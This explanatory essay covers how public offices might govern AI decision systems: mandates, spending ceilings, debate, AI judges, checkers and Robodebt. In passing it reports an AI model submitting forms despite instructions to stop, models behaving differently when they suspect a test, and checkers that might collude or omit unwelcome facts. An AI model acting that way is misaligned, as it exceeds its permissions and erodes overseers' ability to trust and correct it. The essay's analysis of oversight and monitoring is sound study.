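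The mandate also had a gap. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic's instructions banned logins, new accounts, purchases, entering personal data and destructive submissions, but left the model free to submit ordinary forms. A list of forbidden acts covers only what its writers thought of. If they had listed the permitted acts instead, the model would not have been allowed to submit a form until someone added that to the list, though it would also have had to stop more often.

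Even a perfect list depends on the system following it. Search Engine Journal describes another test in which the same model was instructed to stop before the final submission but submitted forms several times because it expected one more confirmation page. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This is a stronger limit because a model without a connection cannot submit an online form even if it misreads its instructions.

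### When a system suspects a test

An office will want to test a system before granting or renewing its mandate. These tests, like searches for bias, are less useful if the system behaves differently when it detects signs that it is being tested.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests new models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let people monitor these systems are weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether someone was evaluating it, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese report on AISI's findings.

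It is harmless for an AI system to consider that it might be in a test if it then behaves as it would anyway. The blogger cheema (2026) therefore wants developers to report how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test, and complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic has published little or nothing about this for Mythos 5.2.

Models can also, unexpectedly, behave better in real work than in tests. OpenAI compared how often six of its models respected warnings in a test and in similar real programming work. All six respected them more often in real work, by 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The comparison covered only six models, and the test cases only roughly matched the real ones. Still, models that scored higher in the test tended to do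 better in real work too. An office could have used such a test to choose between models, but not to predict how often the chosen one would ignore a warning.

Officials can avoid much of this problem by reviewing real decisions, selected only after the system has made them. This will teach them about situations that have come up, but not about an emergency that hasn't happened yet. They also have to understand what they find. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* that a regulator can insist on transparency and still be unable to tell whether a system is transparent.

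### What needs a limit beforehand

Later review can correct a mistake only after it has happened. That doesn't help when the mistake has demolished a building or killed a patient, and it comes too late for catastrophic mistakes so rare that sampling misses them. Actions that are irreversible or carry a small risk of catastrophe therefore need limits that apply before the system acts.

For money, the limits are simple to work out. A ceiling of 5,000 euros keeps the cost of any single bad repair to that amount, but a system that approved a thousand repairs overnight could still spend 5 million. The department therefore needs a ceiling on the total too, and the most it can lose before anyone looks is

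largest possible loss = spending limit per day × days between reviews

If the system may spend 20,000 euros a day and officials review its work every five days, a fault can cost at most 100,000 euros before they have a chance to find it. A department that could not bear that loss would have to lower the daily limit or review more often. If the reviewers miss the fault, the loss can exceed 100,000 euros because it continues into the next period.

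Ceilings also block a sensible repair that costs 6,000 euros. The department can send such cases to a person for approval, as long as there are few of them. In the flood-defence example, a system that set the budget within limits did at least as well as one that only gave advice, whatever its bias.

Some acts are unsafe even once, so the department might forbid the system to cut off heating in winter or order a demolition. It might also put a timelock on acts that it can't forbid but couldn't easily undo. Engin and colleagues use the term "non-delegable core" for decisions for which a human must remain answerable, however capable the system becomes.

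The safest limits are ones a simple program outside the AI system can enforce, as when the bank's software refuses any payment above the ceiling. Such a program can check sums, dates and addresses, but not whether the system treats tenants fairly. Someone has to judge fairness case by case, so the department still depends on samples and complaints to check it.

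## AI systems that check other AI systems or speak for people

Simple programs can't judge fairness, and officials can't read 80,000 cases a day. One answer is to add more AI. A second system could check the first one's decisions. Two systems could argue opposite sides of a question in front of a person, who then decides. A system could also represent the residents, working out what they would accept and objecting on their behalf.

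All of these ideas assume that the added system will usually be right when the first one is wrong.

### Why checking can be cheaper than finding

Suppose a hospital has to give each of 30 nurses one of three shifts on a certain day, following rules such as no early shift after a late one. There are 3³⁰ possible rotas, or about 206 trillion. Finding a good one may take a long search, but anyone can check a finished rota by comparing its 30 lines with the rules, even if they don't trust whoever made it.

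Mathematical proofs can also be much easier to understand than to find. Hao Huang proved the sensitivity conjecture in 2019, after others had failed for decades. In *Sensitivity Conjecture resolved*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson guessed that finding the proof had been hundreds of thousands or millions of times as hard as fully understanding it.

Software can now check proofs that specialists find hard to follow. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones on random data. Its research system, running a then-unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day. AI also wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a program check whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Two independent implementations of Lean accepted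 it, according to Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026). Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, did not fully understand the proof but considered it correct, according to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*.

A minister would often like to rely on reasoning without following it, as a mathematician can with Lean. But Lean checks only that the proof establishes the statement someone typed in. As Infobae notes, a human reader has to confirm that this statement matches the published conjecture. This is a small task for a mathematician compared with checking the proof, but the equivalent check may be the hardest part for a government.

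A program could certify that a housing department repaired every boiler within two days, but not that the department was fair until someone defines fairness, and tenants and taxpayers may define it differently. Public decisions also depend on facts. If a medical report mistakenly states that a man can climb stairs, a program can reason correctly from the report and still reach the wrong conclusion that he doesn't qualify for a ground-floor flat.

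Offices can still use certificates for parts of a decision. A benefits system could attach to each refusal the rule and facts it used, in a form that lets a simple program check that the refusal follows from them. Officials would then have to check only whether the facts were correct and the rule was the right one.

### Why opposed advocates may find more

Courts seldom have certificates either, and many rely on lawyers who argue opposite sides. In *Advocates* (1999), the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole explained why opposing lawyers can uncover more than a neutral investigator would.

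Suppose a council is deciding whether to expand a library, close it or leave it alone. There may be a good reason to expand it, a good reason to close it, both or neither. If the council learns of both or neither, it leaves the library alone. Looking for each reason costs an investigator 12,000 euros and has a 40% chance of success. The council can't see how hard anyone looked, so it pays a fee only if the findings lead it to expand or close the library.

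A neutral investigator who looks for only one of the reasons has a 40% chance of earning the fee. Looking for both raises the chance only to 48%, because the reasons cancel out if the investigator finds both. The extra eight points justify another 12,000 euros of work only if the fee is at least 150,000 euros, so the council would pay at least 72,000 on average. If it instead hires an advocate for each side and pays only the winner, each has a 24% chance of winning. A fee of 50,000 euros is then enough, and the council pays 24,000 on average for the same two searches.

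If each search costs *K* and succeeds with probability *x*, the lowest fees that work are

neutral investigator: *K* ÷ (*x* × (1 − 2*x*))

advocate: *K* ÷ (*x* × (1 − *x*))

As *x* approaches one half, the neutral investigator's fee grows without limit. Above one half, a second search lowers the chance of being paid, so no fee of this kind would get a neutral investigator to look on both sides. An investigator who found reasons on both sides would also gain by hiding one of them. Advocates hide evidence too, but their opponents have a strong incentive to look for it.

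Part of this argument does not apply to AI, because extra work doesn't burden software, but the part about rewards may. If a developer trains a system to produce recommendations that people adopt, the system may learn to leave out whatever makes them hesitate. A second system to look for those omissions costs little to run, but it needs the same access to records as the first. A tenants' advocate that can't open the repair files can't check what was left out of them.

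### Debate before a human judge

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems by having them debate each other. Two systems defend different answers to a question, taking turns to make short statements. A person then picks the winner, and training rewards it. The researchers hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, which would make honesty the winning strategy.

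A good debate between AI systems narrows a large question to a small one that a person can check. Suppose one system argues for closing a library because visits fell by half, and the other replies that the building was shut for repairs from January to June. The judge can check that reply by reading the page with the opening dates instead of the library's whole file.

A mathematical argument also supports the proposal. A judge with limited time who reads one side's written solution can settle problems in NP, the class whose correct answers are quick to verify. If the same judge watches a debate between perfect players, the judge can settle problems in PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe is a much larger class. Real debaters aren't perfect, so the result shows what debate could achieve at best.

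In early experiments in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues showed people short arguments for rival answers to questions about a long text, but the arguments did not help them choose correctly. Longer debates worked better in 2023, when Julian Michael and colleagues asked people who had read a story to debate questions about it in front of judges who hadn't. The judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time with no help.

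In those last two experiments, debaters could quote the story and the judges could see which quotations were genuine, which gave the judges something close to a certificate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), by Salman Rahman and colleagues, tested a more political subject by asking people to judge factual claims about Covid-19. Those who heard two opposed AI advisers were about 10% more accurate than those who heard one. The gain was about 15% for people with mainstream views but only about 5% for sceptics. Debate therefore had a smaller benefit for the people who were more likely to start out wrong.

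All these debaters were much weaker than current models. Stronger ones may expose lies better, but they may also build arguments too complicated for anyone to follow, a problem Beth Barnes and Christiano described in 2020. For example, a system could defend a bad pension plan in 200 plausible steps, one of them false. Its opponent may recognize that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to find the false step, which leaves the judge without a single step to check.

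Relying on human judges also brings back the speed gap. If each debate takes ten minutes to read, ten officials can judge 480 a day, or 0.6% of the benefits system's decisions. Unless an AI system can replace the judge as well, debate is therefore better suited to a council's few large decisions, or to cases that a claimant disputes.

### When the judge is an AI system

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI judges choose between research proposals in AI safety, a task where no easily checked proof shows which answer is right. The test has 92 pairs of proposals, each labelled with an experienced researcher's preference. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher 60% of the time, while other researchers would have agreed an estimated 77% of the time. The other 18 models scored within the margin of error of guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol,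 even though both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points in either direction. The human figure is also uncertain, because often no other researcher had rated both proposals in a pair and the estimate had to combine scores from different people. Where one person had rated both, agreement was 83%, but there were only 50 such pairs.

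Baig and colleagues also kept only pairs that a researcher had rated at least two points apart on a five-point scale, with strong confidence and after discussing them with a colleague. Before any discussion or filtering, researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each, and their preferences matched those of their peers only 53% of the time. A commenter on *TASTE*'s LessWrong post objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Even a perfect score would only mean that a model agreed with the experts, who could be wrong about which research will succeed.

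Some of the models' mistakes matter for any office considering an AI judge. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions warning against this. An AI judge might similarly overrate a bid that repeats the tender's wording.

AI does far better when an experiment produces a score. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems and measured how much computing they needed to reach a given result. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human expert on each task. The model could run an experiment, see the result and try again, which a minister choosing a pension plan cannot do.

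In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), the best AI judge at ranking research proposals was GPT-4.1, an older model. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.48 with those of a human panel, compared with 0.61 for individual human reviewers. AI judges were closer to people on clarity and detail than on novelty and feasibility. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that training models on scientists' preferences helps. The trained models predicted scientists' choices between ideas 62% to 69% of the time, while scientists agreed with one another about 61% of the time. A model trained this way could save experts time, but it would tend to repeat any mistake that most of them make.

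### Agents that represent a population

A tenants' association might want an AI system that reads every proposed repair policy overnight and objects to any that tenants would oppose. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes such representatives because regulators work much more slowly than AI systems. In its example, a powerful company's AI obtains permits for a project that displaces many people before they can respond democratically. AI representatives could negotiate limits on such a project in real time.

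An AI representative has to predict what people would think of a proposal they have never seen. It can extrapolate from their earlier preferences, but a preference does not include the reason for it. A resident who voted against a tram may have disliked the noise or the cost, and the representative would need to know which to predict their view of a quiet but expensive bus. Edelman and colleagues therefore propose "thick models of value", which record values together with their justifications and social context.

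One existing method is moral graph elicitation. A language model interviews people about a difficult choice and asks what they would consider in making it. Participants then judge whether someone who moved from one of these considerations to another would become wiser. A program combines these judgments to find the considerations that the group regards as wisest. In a test on how ChatGPT should answer sensitive questions, 89% of a representative sample of Americans agreed that the process and the result were fair, even if the group did not judge their own consideration to be the wisest. This is encouraging, but the participants did not risk a serious personal loss, such as losing a home.

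Some evidence also suggests that models can predict individual opinions. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues built AI agents from two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. The agents matched people's survey answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. But these were standard survey questions, and an AI representative would matter most on new ones.

An office could test an AI representative by having it predict what 500 randomly chosen residents will say about the next proposal, and then asking those residents. The average accuracy could still mislead. If a new kerb makes no difference to 95% of residents, a system that predicts indifference for everyone will be right 95% of the time and wrong about every wheelchair user. The office would have to publish separate results for the groups that a proposal affects most.

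Edelman and colleagues criticize agents that extrapolate from past preferences because they "lack accountability" and assume that preferences stay fixed. They want their own agents to give justifications that people can audit, but they leave open how such agents could remain legitimate when they act too fast for people to oversee them in real time. An audit can show that an agent reasoned from values people had actually expressed, but it doesn't let them reject a deal the agent has already made for them. Voters can remove a politician who misjudges them, and the people an agent represents would need a similar power over it. They could have a month to cancel its agreements, for example, but the process would then no longer run at machine speed.

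### Do the checkers fail independently?

A council could give the tenants one AI representative and the landlords another, but if both run on the same model, they may overlook the same thing. AI checkers can share blind spots too. Suppose the benefits system gets 800 of its 80,000 daily decisions wrong, and each checker misses 10% of mistakes. Two checkers that fail independently would together miss only 1%, or about 8 mistakes a day, but two with shared blind spots would miss more.

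Now suppose that 5% of mistakes come from a new rule that every checker misreads. Each still misses 10% of all mistakes, because it does better on the rest. The share that *k* checkers all miss is

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *m*ᵏ

where *c* is the share of mistakes in the common blind spot and *m* is the share of the other mistakes that each checker misses, here about 5.3%.

| Number of checkers | Mistakes all of them miss per day, if they fail independently | Mistakes all of them miss per day, with a shared blind spot |
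|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 8 | 42 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 40 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 40 |

When AI checkers share a blind spot, those beyond the second catch almost no additional mistakes. An office can't detect a shared blind spot by testing the checkers separately, because each one misses 10% of mistakes whether or not they share one. It has to give two checkers the same known mistakes and count how often both miss the same one.

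Engineers met this problem long before language models. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. Across a million tests, several versions failed on the same input far more often than would be expected if their failures were independent. Some parts of the task were harder than others, and different people made mistakes on the same parts.

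AI models have more in common than those students. Developers train them on many of the same websites, and sometimes on text that other models wrote. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. Models from the same supplier made more similar errors, but the errors of the larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even across suppliers. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models from eight suppliers, and only one model did clearly better than chance. Buying a checker from another company therefore helps, but probably less than a council would expect.

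Using several copies of one model helps even less. In *rTaste* (2026), models read a new research paper and proposed small follow-up experiments. On average, a team of agents from one model did not propose measurably better experiments than a single agent.

A checker built from the system it inspects may inherit the fault it should find. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes a study by Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues, who gave small models a fixation on either Italian food or military submarines. They used these models to build "activation oracles", which interpret another model's internal activity. Each oracle tended to miss the fixation of the model it was built from but could still detect the other one. The models were tiny and the faults artificial, but few offices would know which faults their own checker had inherited.

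Another danger is collusion, in which the checker may notice a mistake but let it pass. AI systems can collude without an explicit agreement. In simulations that Emilio Calvano and colleagues published in 2020, simple pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. An office that rewards its checker for keeping cases moving could similarly teach it to stop objecting. Debate gives the two sides opposite rewards, which discourages collusion, but two copies of a system with a common aim could still both avoid a subject.

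In 2023 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues tested using a weaker model, which developers have more reason to trust, to pick out a stronger model's most suspicious work for people to review. A weaker model is less able to plan a deception, but also less able to interpret the work it checks. An AI checker may be best paired with something completely different, such as a thermometer in the flat or a tenant with a phone.

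### Who checks the last checker?

Every added checker raises the question of who checks it. In *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, Ghoroghi (2026) proposes placing a physics-based simulation of a building between its heating and other equipment and the AI agents that control them, so that a command that breaks the rules never takes effect. But faulty sensors or bad calibration can make the simulation wrong. Ghoroghi therefore asks who will audit it, how it will declare its margin of error, and what people can do if it wrongly blocks or permits something. Ghoroghi compares the simulation to an imperfect court, which is still very different from no court. The comparison is fair as long as the building's managers don't remove other safeguards because they trust the simulation.

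Checkers also raise false alarms that people have to review. Suppose each of three checkers independently flags 2% of the benefits system's correct decisions by mistake. If any one checker can send a case to the ten officials, they receive about 4,700 correct decisions a day but can read only 800 files. If at least two checkers have to agree, the officials receive only about 94 correct decisions a day, along with some 750 real mistakes. With the shared blind spot, about 46 mistakes a day then get through, compared with 40 when any one checker can send a case.

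The officials could nearly keep up with those flagged files, but reading them would teach them nothing about the 46 mistakes. To find those, they have to look at decisions that the checkers passed. If they use 200 of their 800 daily readings for a random sample of those decisions, they will find one of the missed mistakes about once every nine working days. Once they recognise that the checkers have misread the new rule, they can search for every case it affected.

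## Procedures that bring lived experience into decisions

A claimant who loses money because a system misread a rule often knows about the mistake long before anyone finds it in a sample of files. Hearings, juries, citizens' assemblies, local discretion and appeals can bring that knowledge to whoever decides. A system without a body may lack such knowledge, a stake in the outcome or the standing to judge, and these procedures differ in which of the three they supply.

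### What each procedure supplies

A hearing mainly gives the decision-maker knowledge. The person affected adds facts missing from the file and argues about how the rule applies to them. The decision-maker gains no personal stake in the outcome, but may find it harder to take a harsh decision lightly after meeting the person it hurts. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) cites two legal philosophers who thought hearings did more than supply knowledge. Lon Fuller defined adjudication by the chance to present proofs and reasoned arguments. Jeremy Waldron argues that such procedures respect people by treating them as having their own view of how a law applies to them. On either account, a hearing gives people some standing in their own case even if they reveal nothing new.

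Jurors contribute mainly their standing to judge, as ordinary citizens who could one day be on trial themselves. They also know something about how local people behave, but they must decide on the evidence, and courts exclude anyone with a personal interest in the case.

Organisers choose the members of a citizens' assembly by lot, so that the group roughly resembles the population. Members listen to experts and to people the issue affects, discuss it over several weekends and make recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 2016 to 2018, made up of 99 citizens and a judge, recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion, and the ban ended only after about two-thirds of voters agreed in a referendum. Assembly members have a stake in the result because they will live under it, and together they know a good deal about ordinary life. Their standing is weaker than a parliament's, because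 voters did not elect them and cannot remove them.

Local discretion lets an official who meets the person affected by a decision depart from the general rule. The official can then use what they learn in person, including things a social worker notices on a home visit but can't record on a form. An official who lives nearby may also have a stake in the outcome, which can lead to favouritism toward relatives.

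An appeal to a person brings in knowledge of a single case, usually from someone who already has a good idea of what went wrong. It also gives the decision standing, because an accountable person makes the final one.

In all of these procedures, any stake or standing belongs to the people who take part and not to the AI system.

### What Robodebt's recipients knew

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which claimed debts from welfare recipients by averaging their yearly income, failed even though hundreds of thousands of people knew what was wrong with their own cases. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights of a tax year, then lost her job and lived on benefits for the other 13. The software would spread her A$26,000 evenly, at A$1,000 a fortnight, so she would seem to have hidden A$13,000 of earnings while on benefits.

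The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* describes a recipient who had worked full-time for six months and then gone back to study. She found it "really obvious" that the department had averaged her income over the whole year, and could have explained the mistake in a sentence. According to the same article, about 53% of Australia's casual workers had pay that varied between pay periods.

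A Royal Commission investigated the scheme. Its overview, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes several points at which this knowledge could have reached the department.

The earliest opportunity to consult was the design stage, in 2014 and 2015, but the department consulted no outside group with an interest in welfare. Any advocate for casual workers could have told it that these workers have irregular incomes, and a consultation would have put that on record before the first letter went out.

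The letters were the next opportunity. Before Robodebt, officers had reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, the employer. By late 2016 the new system was sending 20,000 letters a week, and recipients had to disprove the figures themselves for periods up to five years earlier, though the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Staff left the compliance division's phone number off the letters to push people online. Many letters went to old addresses, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact. Some of those who logged on confirmed their correct yearly total without any warning that the system would average it. A phone call with an officer with discretion to drop the case would have prevented many of these debts.

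The debt notices did not explain how the debts were calculated. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging. It is hard to find the error in a calculation you can't see, so writing out the sums in each notice would have helped.

Some recipients did appeal, and tribunal members cancelled their debts because an average alone could not prove what anyone had earned in a given fortnight. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish first-level decisions. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the cases would have become public if the department had appealed to the second level, but the department did not appeal.

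So the knowledge had reached someone with the authority to act on it, but only one case at a time. Stopping the scheme would have required the tribunal to publish its decisions and the department to apply them to similar cases. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) makes 57 recommendations, including publishing significant first-level decisions, consulting advocates and frontline staff, and offering more face-to-face help.

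It took two Federal Court cases to end Robodebt's income averaging. A 2025 settlement brought total redress to about A$2.4 billion, according to The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*.

### The part that was human policy

Robodebt's central fault was a rule people had chosen, which was to average everyone's income. Clerks applying it by hand would have demanded the same wrong debts. Automation made things worse by raising the number of cases and removing the officer who used to phone people, but the department wanted both changes because they were how the scheme was supposed to save money.

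Some officials also knew about the problem. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not fit the law, which based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), one official intentionally misled colleagues during the drafting of that proposal, and in 2017 another intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The commission found too little admissible evidence to prosecute either official and cleared four other people of corruption.

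Consultation would have done little to change the minds of officials who already knew, but it might have informed the ministers and the Ombudsman, who relied on those officials. This is a reason to make hearings and appeal decisions public, so that what people say does not have to pass through the department they are complaining about.

### When an assessor cannot overrule the form

Since November 2025, an algorithm has set how much government funding older Australians get for care at home. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers, and the algorithm assigns one of eight funding levels, worth from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. Against expert advice, the government removed assessors' power to override the result, to keep decisions consistent across thousands of people (Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*). Lynda Henderson,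 one of the tool's designers, said she felt "fury" at what it had become.

In October 2026 the Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, found that many of the outcomes were inappropriate and called for a law that lets assessors correct them, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. He also found that the government had not meaningfully consulted on the current version of the tool (UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*). The Senate had already passed a bill to restore the assessors' judgement, but the lower house had not passed it by July, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. The government promises an independent review in the first half of 2027.

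This system collects some lived experience, because an assessor talks to the person about their life, but it loses whatever the form has no box for. The algorithm's consistency is still useful, since two assessors may well rate the same person differently. The department could let assessors override the algorithm if they give written reasons, and count the overrides. If assessors keep raising the level for people with early dementia, the algorithm probably underrates dementia.

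Giving officials discretion in law may not be enough. In 2022 Parliament required officials to consider individual circumstances before cancelling a job seeker's payments, but nobody added that step to the software (iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*). The system unlawfully cancelled 9,642 people's payments before the department stopped it in July 2024 (IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands*).

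### A hearing before a machine

An AI system could hold hearings, and unlike a human judge it could hold thousands at once. Chen and colleagues tested whether such hearings would make a procedure seem fairer. Each participant read about a man called John who lost his case. In different versions, he failed to get a refund for a camera, was refused bail or received the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow the reasoning and see how much each factor mattered. At the algorithm's hearings, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words for the algorithm, which also assessed his credibility and emotions. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

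| Change in the procedure | First study (1,710 Americans, all three cases) | Second study (5,086 Americans, bail only) |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| Hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Understandable decision | +0.31 | +0.30 |

In the second study, a hearing and an understandable decision together raised perceived fairness about as much as replacing the human judge with an algorithm lowered it. So perceived fairness did not differ significantly between an algorithm that offered both and a human judge who offered neither.

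But both features helped human judges about as much as they helped the algorithm, so the humans stayed ahead when the two followed the same procedure. The result is most relevant to offices where people now decide from written files and give poor reasons, as many benefits offices do.

Participants' beliefs about accuracy accounted for about 29% of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness for 27%. Beliefs about whether the judge understood John's perspective accounted for 12%, and beliefs about whether John felt he had a voice for only 2%. This breakdown rests on strong assumptions that the researchers could not verify. If it is roughly right, people's doubts about AI judges have more to do with accuracy than with an AI's lack of a body. Still, the participants were judging a stranger's case, in 2020 and 2021, and might feel differently about their own.

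John lost in every version, so the hearing made the procedure seem fairer without improving his result. A follow-up with 7,651 participants, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), found that the gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even if the review was minimal. It closed completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed process look legitimate. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that people viewed joint human–AI decisions much as they viewed human ones. Public satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that a hearing or a review has any effect on the decision.

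### AI as a mediator

AI can also help people deliberate with one another. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described one such system in *Science*, the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted several statements for the whole group, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system picked the statement with the best predicted support, the members criticised it, and the language model revised it.

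More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the AI's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. The human mediators were ordinary participants, so professionals might have done better. The system used a version of Chinchilla, which is now several generations old, so current models would probably write better statements.

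The system's main limit is that it looks for what people can agree on, and better writing would not change that. A statement that everyone should be able to get to work could win the whole group's support and still leave out the one member who is about to lose their bus service.

A larger trial followed in 2025 in Bowling Green, Kentucky, where about 8,000 residents of the city and its county discussed the area's future online. They submitted some 4,000 ideas and cast more than a million votes on them, and AI software from Google's Jigsaw unit sorted the ideas and summarised the results. This was closer to a large survey than to an assembly, since the participants were self-selected and never met. One person could still check the summary against the original ideas, because reading them all would take about seven hours at an average speed if each ran to 25 words.

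### Closing a bus route

Suppose a city's AI system proposes closing bus route 14. The route costs 600,000 euros a year and carries 250 passengers a day, 300 days a year, which comes to 8 euros a trip. The system would spend the money on a busier road instead, where it predicts 150,000 extra trips a year at 4 euros each.

| Question | Who can answer it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many people ride, when, and at what cost? | The city's data | 12 people take the 5:20 a.m. bus |
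| How far is the next stop? | The city's data | Under 500 metres for most riders |
| Can riders manage that walk? | Riders | Some cannot, because it is a steep hill |
| What happens to the 5:20 passengers without the bus? | Riders | They clean the hospital and would miss the start of their shift |
| How much may a few people lose so that many can gain? | Elected councillors | The council has to decide |

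The city can answer the first two questions from data, so a public meeting about them would waste people's time. Some of the riders' answers could also become data later. For instance, the city could add slopes to its maps, but somebody has to tell it about the hill first.

The cleaners' answer also suggests a new option, which is to keep the 5:20 bus and one bus home. If those are two of 24 daily journeys that each cost the same, keeping them costs 50,000 euros a year, enough to pay for 12,500 trips on the busier road. The AI system can work this out in seconds and compare it with the price of a shared taxi, but it cannot settle whether twelve people's jobs are worth more than 12,500 trips by other people. Councillors have the standing to decide that because voters elected them, and they have a stake in the decision because they can be voted out.

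### Is participation worth the trouble?

Participation slows decisions. Closing route 14 would give the city a net gain of 75,000 trips a year, so a month's delay for hearings would lose about 6,000 trips, a small loss for a decision that may last ten years. Hearings on every case would be impractical for the benefits system, which makes 80,000 decisions a day, because ten officials holding half-hour hearings could hear only 160 people a day. Such an office can instead consult people about the rule before the system applies it, and keep individual hearings for appeals and the most serious decisions.

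Participants may also be unrepresentative. A weekday evening meeting at the town hall tends to attract people with free evenings, and someone who has to catch a bus at 5:20 the next morning may not come. The usual remedy is to choose people by lot, but it matters who is in the draw. If the city has 200,000 residents, an assembly of 100 drawn from all of them has only about a 0.6% chance of including any of the twelve cleaners, whereas a random sample of 20 from route 14's regular riders, if there are 125 of them, has an 89% chance. An assembly that mirrors the whole city is better suited to deciding how much the city should spend on quiet routes than to finding out who needs this one, which a councillor could do by taking the 5:20 bus.

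A hearing may soothe people without affecting the decision, as it did in John's case, and this is the hardest objection to answer. A council can test for this by publishing its provisional decision before each hearing and recording what it changed afterwards. It should also reply in writing to every new fact. If fifty hearings in a row change nothing, the proposals may have been unusually good or nobody may have been listening, and the replies would help show which. Telling the cleaners how much it would cost to keep their bus is a sign that someone worked it out, unlike merely thanking them for their contribution.

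## Whether a well-designed arrangement would be legitimate

Suppose the council holds good hearings and responds to every new fact passengers raise. Its AI system then redraws the bus network under a mandate the council can withdraw, and more people get to work on time. A passenger whose bus service was cut could still ask what gives the system, or the council that relies on it, the right to decide. Good results and fair procedures are part of the answer, but philosophers disagree about whether they are enough because they disagree about what makes any government legitimate.

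### Three accounts of legitimacy

The American philosopher John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only if officials use it under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens could endorse. Officials must therefore justify what they do with reasons that people of different faiths and outlooks could accept, which Rawls called public reason. An official could justify cutting a bus route by saying that it costs 8 euros a trip and that the money would carry more people elsewhere. Saying that a model gave the route a score of 0.31 would not justify the cut unless somebody could explain what the score measures and why it should count. Rawls was thinking mainly of constitutions and basic rights, but his idea of public justification applies to smaller decisions too.

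Joseph Raz thought of authority as a service. On his account, someone has authority over you if you would act better on the reasons you already have by following their instructions than by relying on your own judgement. Drivers already have reason to keep out of an ambulance's way, so a traffic system that is better than they are at clearing a path may have authority over which lane they use. They don't have to understand its reasoning, but they need to be able to judge how well it has worked. Raz also thought that on some matters it is more important to decide for yourself than to decide correctly.

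Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination. A slave whose master is kind and never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. A government avoids dominating its citizens only if they share control over it equally. An AI system that governed a city without ever making a bad decision would therefore still dominate the residents if they had no way to challenge or stop it.

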